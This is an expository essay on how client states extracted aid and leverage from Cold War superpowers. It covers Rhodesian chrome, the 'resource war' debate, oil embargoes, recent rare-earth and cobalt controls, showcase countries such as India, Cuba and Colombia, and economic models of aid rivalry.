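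In 1971 Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia added a clause to a military spending bill. Under it, the president could no longer ban imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while allowing them from a communist one. The Nixon administration officially opposed the clause, though many in Congress doubted that the White House meant it. The House voted 251 to 100 against removing the clause.

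Staats (1977), in *Implementation of Economic Sanctions Against Rhodesia*, a report by the head of GAO, put American imports under the Byrd Amendment at about $150 million between January 1972 and October 1976, only about 5% of Rhodesia's exports. Much more was leaving through South Africa and other neighbours. The UN estimated Rhodesia's 1974 exports at $600 million, but governments had reported only $64 million in imports. The chrome sales probably mattered more politically, because the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, was openly breaking sanctions it had voted for, and Rhodesia could spend the dollars on its information office there.

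Congress restored the ban on Rhodesian chrome in March 1977. In his statement on signing the law, published by the American Presidency Project, President Carter called it "a central element in our African policy". He exempted shipments already on their way. The ban was easier to accept by then, partly because Rhodesia had begun to sell ferrochrome, a half-finished alloy, which hurt American producers of the alloy. Steelmakers had also adopted a refining process that let them make stainless steel from cheaper South African chrome. Union Carbide, which owned mines in Rhodesia and had lobbied for the Byrd Amendment, had developed the process.

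### The "resource war"

Around 1980 some American conservatives, military officers and mining executives argued that Moscow was trying to cut off the West's minerals. According to Resources' *South Africa's Minerals*, the United States imported nearly all its manganese and about 90% of its chromium, cobalt and platinum-group metals. Much of this came from southern Africa, where Angola and Mozambique had Soviet-backed governments and Soviet-armed guerrillas were fighting for control of other countries. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Strategy in Southern Africa* warned that if the United States lost access to the region's minerals, it could get many of them only from the Soviet Union.

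*The Resource War*, an essay on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, made bolder claims. According to the essay, the Soviet Union had almost stopped exporting minerals and was importing cobalt, platinum, chromium and manganese. It also quoted the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev telling his allies in Prague in 1973 that the Soviet Union aimed to control the treasures of the Persian Gulf and southern Africa. Nixon's book *The Real War* has Brezhnev saying this to Siad Barre of Somalia instead, so the quotation is poor evidence of a plan.

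The economist Hans Landsberg gave the main reply in Resources' *What Next for US Minerals Policy*, arguing that African producers needed to export everything they could "just to stay alive", whatever their governments believed. The Soviet Union could not afford to buy up minerals to keep them from the West, because it needed to sell its own to pay for American grain. Landsberg thought Moscow took advantage of trouble where it found it and had no grand design. He was more worried that a long conflict in southern Africa would stop the mines.

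Angola's Marxist government kept selling oil to the United States through Gulf Oil, while Cuban soldiers guarded the company's installations. Zimbabwe kept exporting chrome to the West after Robert Mugabe, a self-declared Marxist, took power in 1980. Zaire and Zambia raised their prices but did not refuse to sell. When Moscow sharply reduced its sales of manganese and chrome to the United States in 1949, it did little harm because American steelmakers turned to India and other suppliers.

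Advocates of the resource-war view were right that Soviet exports had shrunk. In 1988 GAO reported that the Soviet Union had not been a major supplier of any of ten strategic minerals to the United States since at least 1983. But American factories did not run short. The worst case, a revolution in South Africa, never happened, so its effect on supply is unknown. Landsberg's worry about disorder partly came true. In the early 1990s Zaire's neglected mines broke down and its cobalt output collapsed. The price of cobalt roughly doubled between 1993 and 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. By then Americans got about 22% of their cobalt from recycling.

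South Africa probably gained most from the fear of a resource war. When Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986 over apartheid, it allowed imports of minerals that the president certified as strategic. *Geopolitics and the Cold War Environment* (1995), a case study of chromium, finds that inaccurate and irrelevant information about South Africa's importance influenced the sanctions debate. A producer could benefit when its customers believed they depended on its minerals, even if they could have managed without them.

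### Oil

Oil gave producers more leverage, and for longer. Every industrial country needed it in huge amounts and could not quickly replace the cars, furnaces and power stations that burned it. Exporters could also coordinate through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela had founded in 1960. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. By January 1974 the price had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12.

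Cutting oil output did more damage than refusing to sell to particular countries. Eugene Gholz and Daryl Press explain why in a chapter of Van Evera and Shah's *The Prudent Use of Power in American National Security Strategy* (2010). Tankers can go to any suitable port, so a country that loses one supplier buys from another, whose old customers then buy the first supplier's unsold oil. A selective embargo therefore mostly changes who buys from whom. Pipeline gas is different because the customer may have no other way to get gas.

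The Arab governments got part of what they wanted. The European Community and Japan moved closer to the Arab position within weeks. The United States kept arming Israel, but Kissinger also worked to negotiate Israeli withdrawals, and the embargo on the United States ended in March 1974. Oil exporters could then afford to buy weapons that poorer clients had to ask their patrons for. They also had more to offer a patron, and Meyer and Wesseler find that the superpowers valued them more highly than other countries. In January 1980 President Carter promised to use force against any outside power that tried to control the Persian Gulf. The Soviet Union, a large exporter itself, needed foreign oil much less.

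Buyers eventually adapted, much as they did with cobalt. Western governments built up emergency stocks, power companies moved to coal and nuclear energy, drivers bought smaller cars, and oil companies developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea. OPEC produced about half the world's oil in 1973 and less than a third in 1985. The next year the price fell to around $10 a barrel. In 1987, during the tanker attacks of the Iran–Iraq war, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *The Idea of ‘Resource War’ Has a Last Fling in the Gulf* noted that oil prices had shown little tendency to jump.

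### Rare earths and cobalt in 2025 and 2026

The argument resumed over rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors and missiles. China refines about 90% of them. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them, and some car factories abroad soon had to stop work. In October it announced much wider controls, then suspended those for a year after President Trump met Xi Jinping and lowered some tariffs.

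Landsberg's reply to the resource-war argument works less well for Chinese rare earths. He was writing about poor countries that could not do without the income from their minerals, while China earns very little from rare earths compared with its other exports. But he also warned that American ore would be of little use if refining moved to countries that might not send the metal back. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Chinese producers therefore cannot easily ruin the company by selling cheaply, as investors in Idaho had feared Zaire would do to them.

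The Democratic Republic of Congo (formerly Zaire) banned cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. SMM's industry analysis *Cobalt Value-Chain Deep Research* (2026) describes how the quotas turned a glut into a shortage for Chinese refiners. By June 2026, when it was published, prices had fallen from their peak, partly because more batteries contain no cobalt. *The cobalt market revisited* predicts that such price jumps will recur, since most cobalt is still a by-product, Congo's ore is still the cheapest and the substitutes are often worse.

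Congo's government has also tried to trade minerals for protection. In early 2025 rebels backed by Rwanda captured eastern Congo's two largest cities, and President Félix Tshisekedi offered the United States access to Congolese minerals in return for help. In December 2025 he signed an economic partnership with Washington on the same day as a peace accord with Rwanda, but the rebels took another city within a week.

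## Countries as proof that a system worked

A country could also be useful to a patron by growing richer. Each superpower told poor countries that its system was the way out of poverty, but neither superpower's own growth was good evidence for this, because neither had started out as a newly independent country in Asia or Africa. A poor country that prospered under a patron's guidance would be more convincing evidence. American officials called such a country a showcase.

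The main audience was the governments and people who had not yet chosen between the systems. *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy* (1959) describes a struggle between India and China to "demonstrate whose way of life is the better" to the "uncommitted and underdeveloped world". *John F. Kennedy's Special Message to the Congress on Foreign Aid* (1961) describes the main task of aid as helping to make a "historical demonstration" that economic growth and democracy could go together. Khrushchev expected the socialist countries to win what he called "peaceful competition" with the West. The patrons' own citizens were watching too. According to Brookings' *Aid wars*, which summarizes the historian David Engerman's research, Kennedy took up India's cause partly to please the left wing of his party.

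A patron could usually choose among several countries to show that its system worked, so no candidate could demand much at first. But after publicly praising one, the patron could not easily abandon it.

### India's rival steelworks

India had around 400 million people, an elected government and a long border with communist China. In *The Price of Aid*, which draws on Indian, American, Soviet and British archives, Engerman argues that both superpowers treated India as a testing ground for their ideas about development. Historians discussing the book in *Roundtable Review, Vol. XX, No. 12* largely accept this argument (Raghavan, Bhagavan and colleagues, 2018).

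In early 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to help build a state-owned steelworks at Bhilai in central India, the first Soviet aid project outside the communist bloc. India had approached Japan and West Germany first, and the project used some Western components, but the agreement still alarmed Washington. The United States had been spending about six cents a year on each person its village programmes reached. It then gave much more, and at the peak in the mid-1960s India received as much as an eighth of all American overseas aid. Khrushchev calculated that India got about 70% of its Western aid because of Soviet aid.

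The historian Andreas Hilger found that Soviet officials compared the Indian steelworks at Bhilai to Magnitogorsk, the steel city built under Stalin in the 1930s. They expected the new steel towns to create an Indian working class that would spread socialist values across the country. West Germany helped to build a competing steelworks at Rourkela. The historian Amit Das Gupta thinks Rourkela showed that Western technology was better, because it easily outdid Bhilai, which at first made only railway track.

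American food aid was a poor advertisement for the American system. Much of it was surplus grain the United States wanted to get rid of. When India faced famine in 1951, the Truman administration linked a shipment of wheat to American access to Indian atomic materials, and Nehru complained that this would deprive India of its "self-respect". A Western journalist in New Delhi later called the food programme "an object lesson in how to give aid and win enemies".

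India's economic record was weak evidence for either system. Income per person grew by 0.3% a year from 1961 to 1966 and by 1.2% from 1969 to 1974, while South Korea, an American ally, grew by 8.7%. One Soviet-assisted factory was supposed to produce 29,000 tons of equipment but delivered 500. Manu Bhagavan objects that Engerman does not explain the gap with South Korea and gives few benchmarks for judging aid. Tanvi Madan adds that Indian politicians made many of the decisions that held growth back, and that American aid helped found the Indian Institutes of Technology, which still train engineers for India and the United States. Faster growth would also have been hard to interpret, because India had state steelworks, private companies, Soviet planners and American wheat, and both patrons could have claimed the credit.

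This mixture suited Indian officials, who spoke of "diversifying dependence", as Engerman said in an interview, *Development Politics and India's Cold War Triangle* (Walker 2018). Rival groups in the government also used the superpowers against each other. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis invited foreign economists to lend authority to his plan for state-owned heavy industry, while B. K. Nehru, a finance official, sought Western money partly to steer India away from such plans.

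India's leverage had limits. Around 90% of its aid came as loans. In the early 1960s it asked Washington for money that it could spend on any imports, but the Americans increasingly attached conditions. They wanted action on family planning and less Indian criticism of the Vietnam War. But they also found it hard to abandon India. In 1965, the US ambassador to the UN suggested giving up on India and letting it "go communist". President Johnson replied that people had said the same about China.

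### What Cuba cost

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959 and soon turned to Moscow. A socialist country that did well so close to Florida would be a powerful example for the rest of Latin America. The Soviet Union supported Cuba mainly by buying its sugar for several times what anyone else would pay and selling it oil cheaply. In 1987, according to Cuba Platform's *The Special Period*, the Soviet Union paid about 42 cents a pound for sugar when the world price was less than 7. Cuba could also resell oil it did not use and keep the dollars.

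The Soviet subsidy to Cuba is hard to measure because the two countries traded mostly in roubles that Cuba could not spend elsewhere, and converting these to dollars at the official exchange rate gives misleading results. In *Soviet Subsidy and Voluntarism*, Sovilla (2023) instead estimated what Cuba could have bought by selling its sugar and nickel on the world market, and counted anything it received beyond that as a subsidy. This method leaves out development loans. It also depends on the sugar price one assumes, since the United States paid its favoured suppliers more than the world price. Other estimates, from the CIA, NATO (1980) and Time, are fairly close.

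| Estimate | Period | Soviet aid per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Late 1970s | About $2.2 billion ($6 million a day) |
| NATO | 1979 | Possibly $3.2 billion |
| CIA | 1980 | $3.2 billion |
| CIA | 1981 | $4.5 billion |
| Sovilla, sugar at the world price | 1976–88 average | $3.6 billion |
| Sovilla, sugar at the American price | 1976–88 average | $2.9 billion |
| Cuba Platform | 1986–90 average | $4.3 billion |

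Soviet aid to Cuba helped pay for things that visitors could see, such as free social services and cheap food for everyone. Many people on the left admired Cuba in the 1960s, before the largest subsidies began. Two decades later, observers were still divided, as Perez-Lopez describes in *Bringing the Cuban Economy into Focus*. Some saw full employment and the fastest growth in Latin America, and thought other developing countries should copy Cuba. Others saw a stagnant economy that depended on sugar and Soviet aid. Both could be partly right, because the aid helped pay for what the first group admired.

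Anyone who knew how much Soviet aid Cuba received had reason to doubt it as proof that the system worked. NATO estimated that Cuba received $309 a person in 1978, and that giving Vietnam the same would cost $15.6 billion. Moscow could not afford another client on these terms, so a government that followed Cuba's example could not expect as much aid.

Castro could make expensive mistakes and still keep Soviet support. From 1966 to 1970 he replaced economic planning with a series of personal projects, including a plan to produce ten million tons of sugar in 1970. Cuba had promised the Soviet Union 22 million tons over those years and delivered fewer than 11 million, but Moscow kept sending the agreed goods. Sovilla explains this generosity by Cuba's value as an ally so near the United States and as the site of the Soviet listening post at Lourdes. We therefore can't tell from the subsidies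 how much Moscow would have paid for Cuba only as an example that its system worked.

### Colombia, the Alliance's showcase

Kennedy announced the Alliance for Progress in March 1961, largely in response to the Cuban revolution. It aimed to invest $20 billion of foreign public and private money in Latin America over ten years. In return, its governments promised land reform, fairer taxes and more spending on schools and health. The economist Walt Rostow, one of Kennedy's advisers, had argued that a country with the right foundations would "take off" into lasting growth, and that aid could start the process. If he was right, a few years of American money would be enough to produce a visible success.

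Colombia looked like a good candidate. Its president, Alberto Lleras Camargo, was a reformer and a firm anti-communist who governed through the National Front, a coalition of the two main parties. *From the Alliance for Progress to the Plan Colombia* (Fajardo 2003) is based on American files, which document the case well. The first loans were $12 million for cheap housing and $8 million for farm credit. In December 1961 Kennedy went to Bogotá to open work on Ciudad Techo, a large housing estate. Kennedy's press secretary put the crowds at a million. Before the visit, the State Department had asked Lleras Camargo for the "quiet rounding up" of the most dangerous agitators.

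Colombians were persuaded for a while. An American government survey of seven Latin American countries, reported in 1963, found that 57% of Colombians thought the Alliance benefited the people as a whole, compared with 18% of Argentines and 14% of Brazilians. More than half of the Colombians knew about the Ciudad Techo housing estate. In July 1962 the American ambassador found nearly 5,000 houses under way there but no electricity or sewers, and a muddy field where the two presidents had dedicated a school. By the following May about 30,000 people lived there.

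The aid then shifted toward supporting Colombia's currency. Coffee prices were low and the country was running out of foreign currency, so in April 1962, weeks before a presidential election, Washington lent it $30 million to avoid a painful devaluation. Larger loans of this kind followed. Between 1962 and 1966 they came to about $204 million, while social projects received $77 million from 1961 to 1966. Few voters noticed the benefit of avoiding a devaluation. Karl (2011), in *Alliances for Progress*, also found that party networks diverted some of the money, and that Colombians came to associate the Alliance with an increasingly unpopular National Front.

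American diplomats could see they were losing leverage. In October 1962 the embassy advised against another high-level visit in case it convinced the Colombian government that it was too important to need sound finances. Lleras Camargo's successor, Guillermo Valencia, joked in public that the showcase was ready but there was nothing to put in it. In 1965 the Americans offered him $100 million if he would devalue the currency by about half. He seemed ready to agree in late May, but changed his mind because he did not think he could survive it politically. Johnson's national security adviser warned that giving Valencia the money anyway would be hard to justify to other Latin American governments. The two sides settled on $65 million and a milder devaluation, which Johnson approved "with reluctance, reservation and considerable misgivings". Valencia then broke a promise to freeze wages.

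The next president, Carlos Lleras Restrepo, did even better. In late 1966 he went on television to reject a devaluation that the IMF and the American aid agency wanted. Six months later Colombia received $100 million, its largest such loan ever.

Fajardo gives more weight to Washington's fear of an election defeat than to its fear of embarrassment. American analysts did not expect the guerrillas to win, but they worried that Gustavo Rojas Pinilla, a populist former dictator, might return through the ballot box. His victory would also have been a very public failure for the Alliance. In 1962 one of Kennedy's advisers had proposed that Washington pick one country and "crack the whip" as a warning to the rest, but it could hardly do this to the country it was showing off.

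The United States gained little from its patience with Colombia. Colombia declined to send a frigate to the blockade of Cuba in 1962 or troops to Vietnam, and its diplomats drafted a motion condemning the American invasion of the Dominican Republic. By October 1965 its land reform agency had resettled only 800 of an estimated 600,000 farming families. That December *El Tiempo*, the country's leading newspaper, called Colombia the "broken showcase of the Alliance".

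### Promising to experiment

Some governments received aid for the direction they said they were taking, before they had any results to show. A review essay in Pakistan Monthly Review describes two African examples from Jeremy Friedman's *Shadow Cold War*, a history of the contest between Moscow and Beijing for the Third World. Guinea's president, Sékou Touré, boasted in private that he was turning his country into a "People's Democracy" like those of Eastern Europe. In Algeria, which became independent in 1962, Ahmed Ben Bella called his country a "pilot state" on the way to socialism. The Soviet Union and China both gave aid enthusiastically. In 1964 Khrushchev told the Algerian ambassador that Algeria was key to winning the ideological contest with Beijing.

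Moscow did this although Algeria had banned its Communist Party. Ben Bella still employed some of the party's members, but other governments were harsher. Iraq persecuted its communists while buying Soviet arms, and in 1968 Castro purged a group of Cuban communists for being too loyal to Moscow. The Soviet Union overlooked this treatment. Governments had much more to bargain with than communists out of power, who could not nationalize an industry or welcome Soviet engineers and were unlikely to change sides.

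Such showcases often lasted only as long as their leaders stayed in power. The Algerian army removed Ben Bella in June 1965, and soldiers overthrew governments friendly to Moscow in Ghana in 1966 and Mali in 1968. Friedman argues that in the 1970s the Soviet Union therefore cared less about socialist economies in the Third World and more about disciplined ruling parties that could keep power.

### Who was watching

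The patrons also became less worried about what undecided countries thought. American enthusiasm for Indian development faded under Johnson and ended under Nixon. After Khrushchev fell in 1964, the Soviet Union moved from building factories in India to selling it weapons. This was partly because the results had been disappointing, but China had also become a less attractive model, as the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign of the late 1960s, isolated it from much of the Third World. Once Nixon was courting Beijing as a partner against Moscow, Washington had little reason to pay for India to develop faster than China, or to care what other countries would conclude from India's continuing poverty.

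## How rivalry set the price

India benefited from the Soviet steelworks at Bhilai before the plant made any steel, because the United States responded by increasing its own aid. Other clients hoped for the same reaction. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have tried to work out how much more a client could obtain when it had a second patron, and whether the patrons were wise to provide it.

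### The floor and the ceiling

In *The Stability of Neutralism* (1964), the economist Albert Hirschman treated a poor country's position between the two blocs as a choice by its government that affected how much aid each side gave. If each patron gives less as the country moves towards the other, a government that sides fully with one loses the other's aid. A government near the middle can collect from both, as long as neither patron loses patience.

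In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), Robert Keohane asked why states that had already sided with the United States could still bargain hard. American leaders who believed that every ally mattered to a worldwide contest could not easily threaten to drop one. A small ally could also deal directly with whichever part of the American government needed it most, as the Shah did with the CIA.

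An ally could profit from a rival's offer without accepting it. Wolf (1957) illustrated this in *Soviet Economic Aid in Southeast Asia* with a member of SEATO, the anti-communist alliance that the United States had set up in the region in 1954. If membership costs the country $10 million a year and is worth $50 million to the United States, the two governments will settle on a payment between those figures. If the Soviet Union then offers the country $15 million a year to leave, the least the country will accept rises to $25 million, while the most the United States will pay is still $50 million.

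In this example, a rival's offer raises the least the country will accept but not the most the United States would pay, which is $40 million. If the Soviet Union offered more than that, the United States would do better to let the country go. But the United States would pay more if the country would otherwise join the Soviet side. Patrons found this extra amount, the denial value described earlier, much harder to estimate than the cost of a runway.

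By the time Wolf wrote, the Soviet bloc had promised more than $500 million to India, Afghanistan, Indonesia, Cambodia and Burma, nearly all of it within two years. He doubted that this aid would change how these governments behaved, since they already depended far more on the West and that dependence did not seem to influence them. Soviet deliveries could even damage relations. Burma ordered 60,000 tons of Soviet cement, a year's supply, which arrived at the start of the monsoon, when the country had nowhere to store it. Wolf thought the losses had probably helped to harden Burma's attitude towards the Soviet bloc.

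Patrons also had limited budgets, so matching a rival in one country could mean giving less to another. Williams's *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid* works this out for two donors and two recipients. Suppose each donor has $100 million, the first donor cares equally about both recipients, and every dollar from its rival cancels the effect of 50 cents of its own aid. If the rival splits its money equally, the first donor does the same. If the rival instead gives $80 million to one recipient and $20 million to the other, the first donor's best reply is to give them $65 million and $35 million. Two friendly donors would do the opposite, because each could give less to the country the other was already helping. So a client that attracted a rival's money could expect more from its own patron, partly at the expense of clients that no one else was courting.

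### A model with two patrons

Meyer and Wesseler combine payments and threats in one model. They place each country on a line from 0, where it always sides with the Soviet Union, to 1, where it always sides with the United States. Each country has a position it would choose if both superpowers left it alone. The superpowers announce their payments and threats at the same time, and the country then chooses its position.

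In the model, the payments pull a country towards the superpower that pays, though each extra dollar has less effect than the one before. Each superpower can also threaten to stop trading with a country that moves too far away from it. The country could still trade with the other superpower, so only the difference between the two threats counts. If the country would lose equally from a break with either, the threats cancel out. Neither superpower ever has to carry out a threat, because each country moves just far enough to avoid it.

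Countries are also harder to move near either end of the line. Moving one from 0.8 to 0.9 takes about twice as much pressure as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6, which fits the fact that very few countries outside the blocs ever gave up all their independence.

From these assumptions Meyer and Wesseler derive what a patron should pay a client:

c = β × v × a(1 − a)

- c is the payment.
- v is what the patron thinks the country's siding is worth, measured as the difference between having it wholly on the rival's side and wholly on its own. It therefore includes denial value.
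- a is how far the country already sides with that patron, from 0 to 1.
- β is how well money works. A β of 0.03 means that 1% more aid raises the odds of the country siding with the patron by about 0.03%.

Suppose β is 0.03 and v, the value of the whole line to the patron, is $13.3 billion. A country in the middle, with a at 0.5, should get about $100 million. Another $1 million, a 1% increase, would move it only about 0.000075 along the line, which is worth about $1 million to the patron. The patron stops there because any more money would buy less than it cost. At 0.9, a 1% increase moves the country only about a third as far, so the payment is only $36 million. It is also $36 million at 0.1, where the country is nearly lost.

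Under this formula, even the best-placed client gets less than 1% of what its alignment is worth to the patron, because money has so little effect. A rival's aid raises the payment only for some clients. Suppose Soviet aid to the country at 0.9 rises from $100,000 to $100 million. With Meyer and Wesseler's estimate of 0.035 for the effectiveness of Soviet aid, the country slips to about 0.88 and the American payment rises to about $43 million. In a country already at 0.5, the same Soviet programme would leave the American payment almost unchanged.

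In Wolf's example, a Soviet offer raises the least the client will accept by the full amount of the offer. Wolf's client can threaten to leave altogether, while the countries in Meyer and Wesseler's model can only drift. Washington's reaction to Bhilai looks more like Wolf's example. The steelworks may also have convinced American officials that India mattered more than they had thought, which would raise v. Meyer and Wesseler's model would miss this because it holds v fixed when working out how one superpower reacts to the other.

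### What the Cold War records show

To estimate how well money worked, Meyer and Wesseler used records from 1955 to 1985. They measured a country's exposure to trade threats as the share of its consumption it would lose if a superpower all but stopped trading with it. The average loss was about 0.5% if the United States did this and 0.05% if the Soviet Union did. They measured which side a country took by where its UN General Assembly votes fell between the Soviet and American positions. The sample consists of countries the CIA called non-aligned. This group is much broader than the Non-Aligned Movement and includes formal American allies such as Turkey, Pakistan and the Philippines.

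The votes do reflect some well-known political changes. Chile's votes moved sharply away from those of the United States when the socialist Salvador Allende became president in 1970, and back after General Augusto Pinochet overthrew him in 1973. Governments that voted closer to the United States were also more likely to boycott the 1980 Moscow Olympics.

Patrons often give more aid when a client is drifting away, so simply comparing aid with votes makes aid look less effective than it is. Meyer and Wesseler therefore looked for changes in aid that had little to do with the recipient. Aid rose across Latin America when Kennedy launched the Alliance for Progress and fell when Nixon cut it back, and it changed most in the countries that had been getting the largest shares. For trade, they used the cost of air freight, which fell almost tenfold between 1955 and 1990. This improved access to American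 markets much more for some countries than for others, depending on how far ships had to detour around land.

One study found that doubling a superpower's aid moved a country by about 2.5% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries' positions were spread. That would take a country in the exact middle of the ranking past about 1% of the others. At average levels of aid, it would cost the United States $120 million to move a country from 0.50 to 0.51 in the ranking and more than $2.5 billion to move it to 0.55. The effect mostly faded within three years. The American estimate is imprecise, plausibly ranging from almost zero to about two-thirds above the central figure.

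Trade dependence had a larger effect than aid. If a neutral country stood to lose another 1% of its consumption by breaking with the United States, it would move from 0.50 to 0.53. Washington would have had to multiply its aid payments by about 150 to get the same result.

Jimmy Carter's cuts to military aid provide a separate test. He reduced military aid to Latin America by more than 75%, and the countries that had relied on it most, such as Bolivia and Uruguay, then moved away from the United States relative to Mexico and Brazil, which had received little. The shift was at least twice as large as the main estimates would predict, perhaps because military aid bought more alignment than other kinds of aid. Meyer and Wesseler also find that American military aid was more strongly associated with closer voting than American economic aid was, while for Soviet aid the economic kind had the stronger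 association.

Payments were highest where neither superpower dominated the country's trade. Mexico got little American aid because it already depended on American trade. Mali, which leaned towards Moscow and hardly traded with the United States, also got little. Egypt and Jordan, where both superpowers had some economic influence, received a great deal. Egypt had about 50 times as many people as Trinidad and Tobago but received over 20,000 times as much American aid.

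### What the patrons seemed to think clients were worth

The superpowers spent heavily on aid that worked poorly, so Meyer and Wesseler infer that both placed an enormous value on countries' siding with them. They rearrange the formula to calculate this value, v, from the payment, the country's position and β. For most of the period, each superpower's implied valuation of all the non-aligned countries together is 20–40% of American GDP, though the American figure is much higher in the early years. The table lists the five countries each superpower valued most, with the valuations as shares of American GDP.

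| United States, 1960–64 | Soviet Union, 1960–64 | United States, 1975–79 | Soviet Union, 1975–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 26.4% | Egypt, 5.0% | Egypt, 7.6% | Iraq, 7.8% |
| India, 15.5% | Indonesia, 3.5% | Jordan, 1.5% | Syria, 7.1% |
| Spain, 14.0% | India, 3.4% | Bangladesh, 1.5% | Libya, 5.5% |
| Pakistan, 9.7% | Iraq, 2.4% | India, 1.4% | India, 2.9% |
| Brazil, 5.4% | Afghanistan, 2.0% | Indonesia, 1.3% | Algeria, 1.9% |

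Both superpowers valued countries more when they traded with them more. Being near a war and producing oil also raised a country's value, though the evidence for these two effects is firmer for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

These valuations are hard to take literally, since nobody in Washington would have given up a quarter of the American economy for Turkey. The estimate is so high because Turkey already sided with the United States. In the model, aid could hardly have moved Turkey any closer, so only a huge valuation, v, can explain why Washington kept paying. But the United States had airfields, radar sites and nuclear missiles in Turkey, and much of the aid helped to pay for them. The method counts that rent as payment for Turkey's loyalty.

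The values also depend heavily on β. If aid worked twice as well as the main estimates suggest, as the Carter cuts imply, every valuation would halve. Meyer and Wesseler cite another approach, based on American military spending, that gives values four or five times lower than theirs. They also assume that every dollar of aid had a geopolitical purpose, and accept that this makes their valuations upper bounds.

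A calculation from the same figures puts each superpower's geopolitical benefits from aid at about five times what the aid cost. This does not show that the aid was good value, because the calculation assumes that each patron was paying the right amount and infers from that how much it valued the result. A patron that overpaid out of panic would therefore appear to have valued the result highly.

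UN votes are also a rough measure of which side a state took. Lee (2022) reports in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War* that American officials thought so at the time. They considered only votes on Cold War questions, and also looked at signs such as whether a government had recognized East Germany or accepted Soviet advisers. A state could host an American listening post and still vote against the United States on most colonial questions.

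The model also implies that a client that loses one patron's aid can lose some of the other's, unless it was loyal to the patron that left. Meyer and Wesseler apply the model to the closure of USAID. They expect China to spend less in most poor countries, which already vote closer to China than to the United States, because losing American aid moves these countries further from the middle. Chinese aid would fall by 5–10% in much of Africa, and in Burundi from about 0.8% of GDP to 0.7%. Countries that had been close to the United States, such as Liberia and Colombia, would move towards the middle and could receive more Chinese aid, about 10% more in Liberia's case.

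### Egypt, paid by both sides

Egypt was well placed to get aid from both superpowers. Meyer and Wesseler's figures for 1960–64 imply that Egypt stood about a third of the way from the Soviet position to the American one. Soviet aid to Egypt was worth 0.039% of American GDP and American aid 0.021%, even though Washington restricted its aid in 1956–57 and again in 1963–65.

The Aswan Dam was Egypt's best-known gain from the rivalry, and it came to produce more than half of the country's electricity. It also raised Soviet aid to Egypt by 25–40%, but Meyer and Wesseler estimate that this explains only about 2% of Egypt's move towards Moscow in the late 1950s. Egypt moved no closer after 1960. They think the dam may have stopped Egypt from drifting back towards the United States, in which case the Soviet Union spent a lot of money just to keep Egypt's position unchanged.

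Egypt began to turn towards the United States before it received large American payments. Its new president, Anwar Sadat, wanted more and better weapons than Moscow would send, and the two governments quarrelled over Soviet use of Egyptian airfields. In 1972 Sadat expelled most of the Soviet military advisers. Moscow still supplied Egypt in the 1973 war against Israel, but Egypt was already voting more often with the United States at the UN. By 1976 Egypt depended so heavily on American wheat that the political scientist Steven David, in *Choosing Sides* (1991), placed "Egypt's jugular vein" in Iowa, Nebraska and the Dakotas.

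Egypt and Israel reached the Camp David accords under Carter's sponsorship in 1978 and signed a peace treaty the next year. American aid to Egypt rose more than fivefold. Meyer and Wesseler estimate that this aid accounts for about 10% of Egypt's overall shift towards the United States in the late 1970s.

Money was probably not Sadat's main reason for changing patrons. He wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and only the United States had enough influence over Israel to help him get it. The Soviet Union could offer weapons for another war but could not get Israel to withdraw. American aid also paid for peace between Egypt and Israel, which UN votes do not measure but which was worth a good deal more to Washington than Egypt's vote. With Egypt at peace, Israel's other neighbours had little chance of defeating it, and the United States had less reason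 to fear another airlift or oil embargo.

### Money without conditions

Rivalry affected the terms of aid as well as the amount. Lee studied American economic aid from 1955 to 1970 and found money without conditions in the Public Law 480 food aid programme. The United States sold surplus crops to poor countries for their own currency, then gave or lent much of it back. Some of the money had an agreed purpose, such as defence, a development project or loans to private companies. One category, "Loans to Governments", had no agreed purpose, and the recipients repaid very little, so it was close to free cash.

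Lee used treaties and 466 American diplomatic documents to classify the recipients by how American officials saw them: as clients of the United States, as neutrals outside communist influence (such as Austria), or as "swing states" open to both sides (such as Egypt and India). He left out communist countries.

On average, unconditional loans made up about 5% of a country's American economic aid. The share was about 16 percentage points higher in swing states than in other countries, after adjusting for income, population and other factors. Neutral countries outside communist influence got no larger a share than allies did, so a country had to be open to the other side, not just neutral, to get a larger share.

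Lee argues that the United States wanted different things from allies and swing states. Allies were already anti-communist, and Washington wanted them to become rich and strong enough to resist the Soviet Union, so it tied their aid to development. It wanted swing states to stay out of the Soviet camp, and attaching conditions to their aid would have caused quarrels. Earlier researchers concluded that Washington simply rewarded its allies. Lee thinks they did so because most of them used data from the 1970s onwards, when many formal allies no longer received aid.

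The finding is firm for the share of aid but weaker for the total, where the difference between groups was no longer statistically reliable under Lee's stricter test. Some of the difference may also reflect how much food India and Egypt needed, because the programme depended on food sales. Both bought a great deal of American wheat, which gave Washington a great deal of local currency to lend back. Lee does not count military aid, which mattered a lot to allies. So swing states got money on easier terms from Washington, but the evidence does not show that they always got more of it. Temporary members of the Security Council received extra aid in busy years, which fits the same logic of paying for influence where it was uncertain.

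### Did the patrons overpay?

Near the end of the Cold War, American scholars debated whether the Third World had been worth the trouble. Stephen Walt, in *The Case for Finite Containment* (1989), and Stephen Van Evera, in *Why Europe Matters, Why the Third World Doesn't* (1990), argued that power came mainly from industry. Western Europe and Japan had a great deal of industry and the Third World had very little, so the Soviet Union could have gained a dozen poor clients without becoming much stronger. Both made an exception for Persian Gulf oil.

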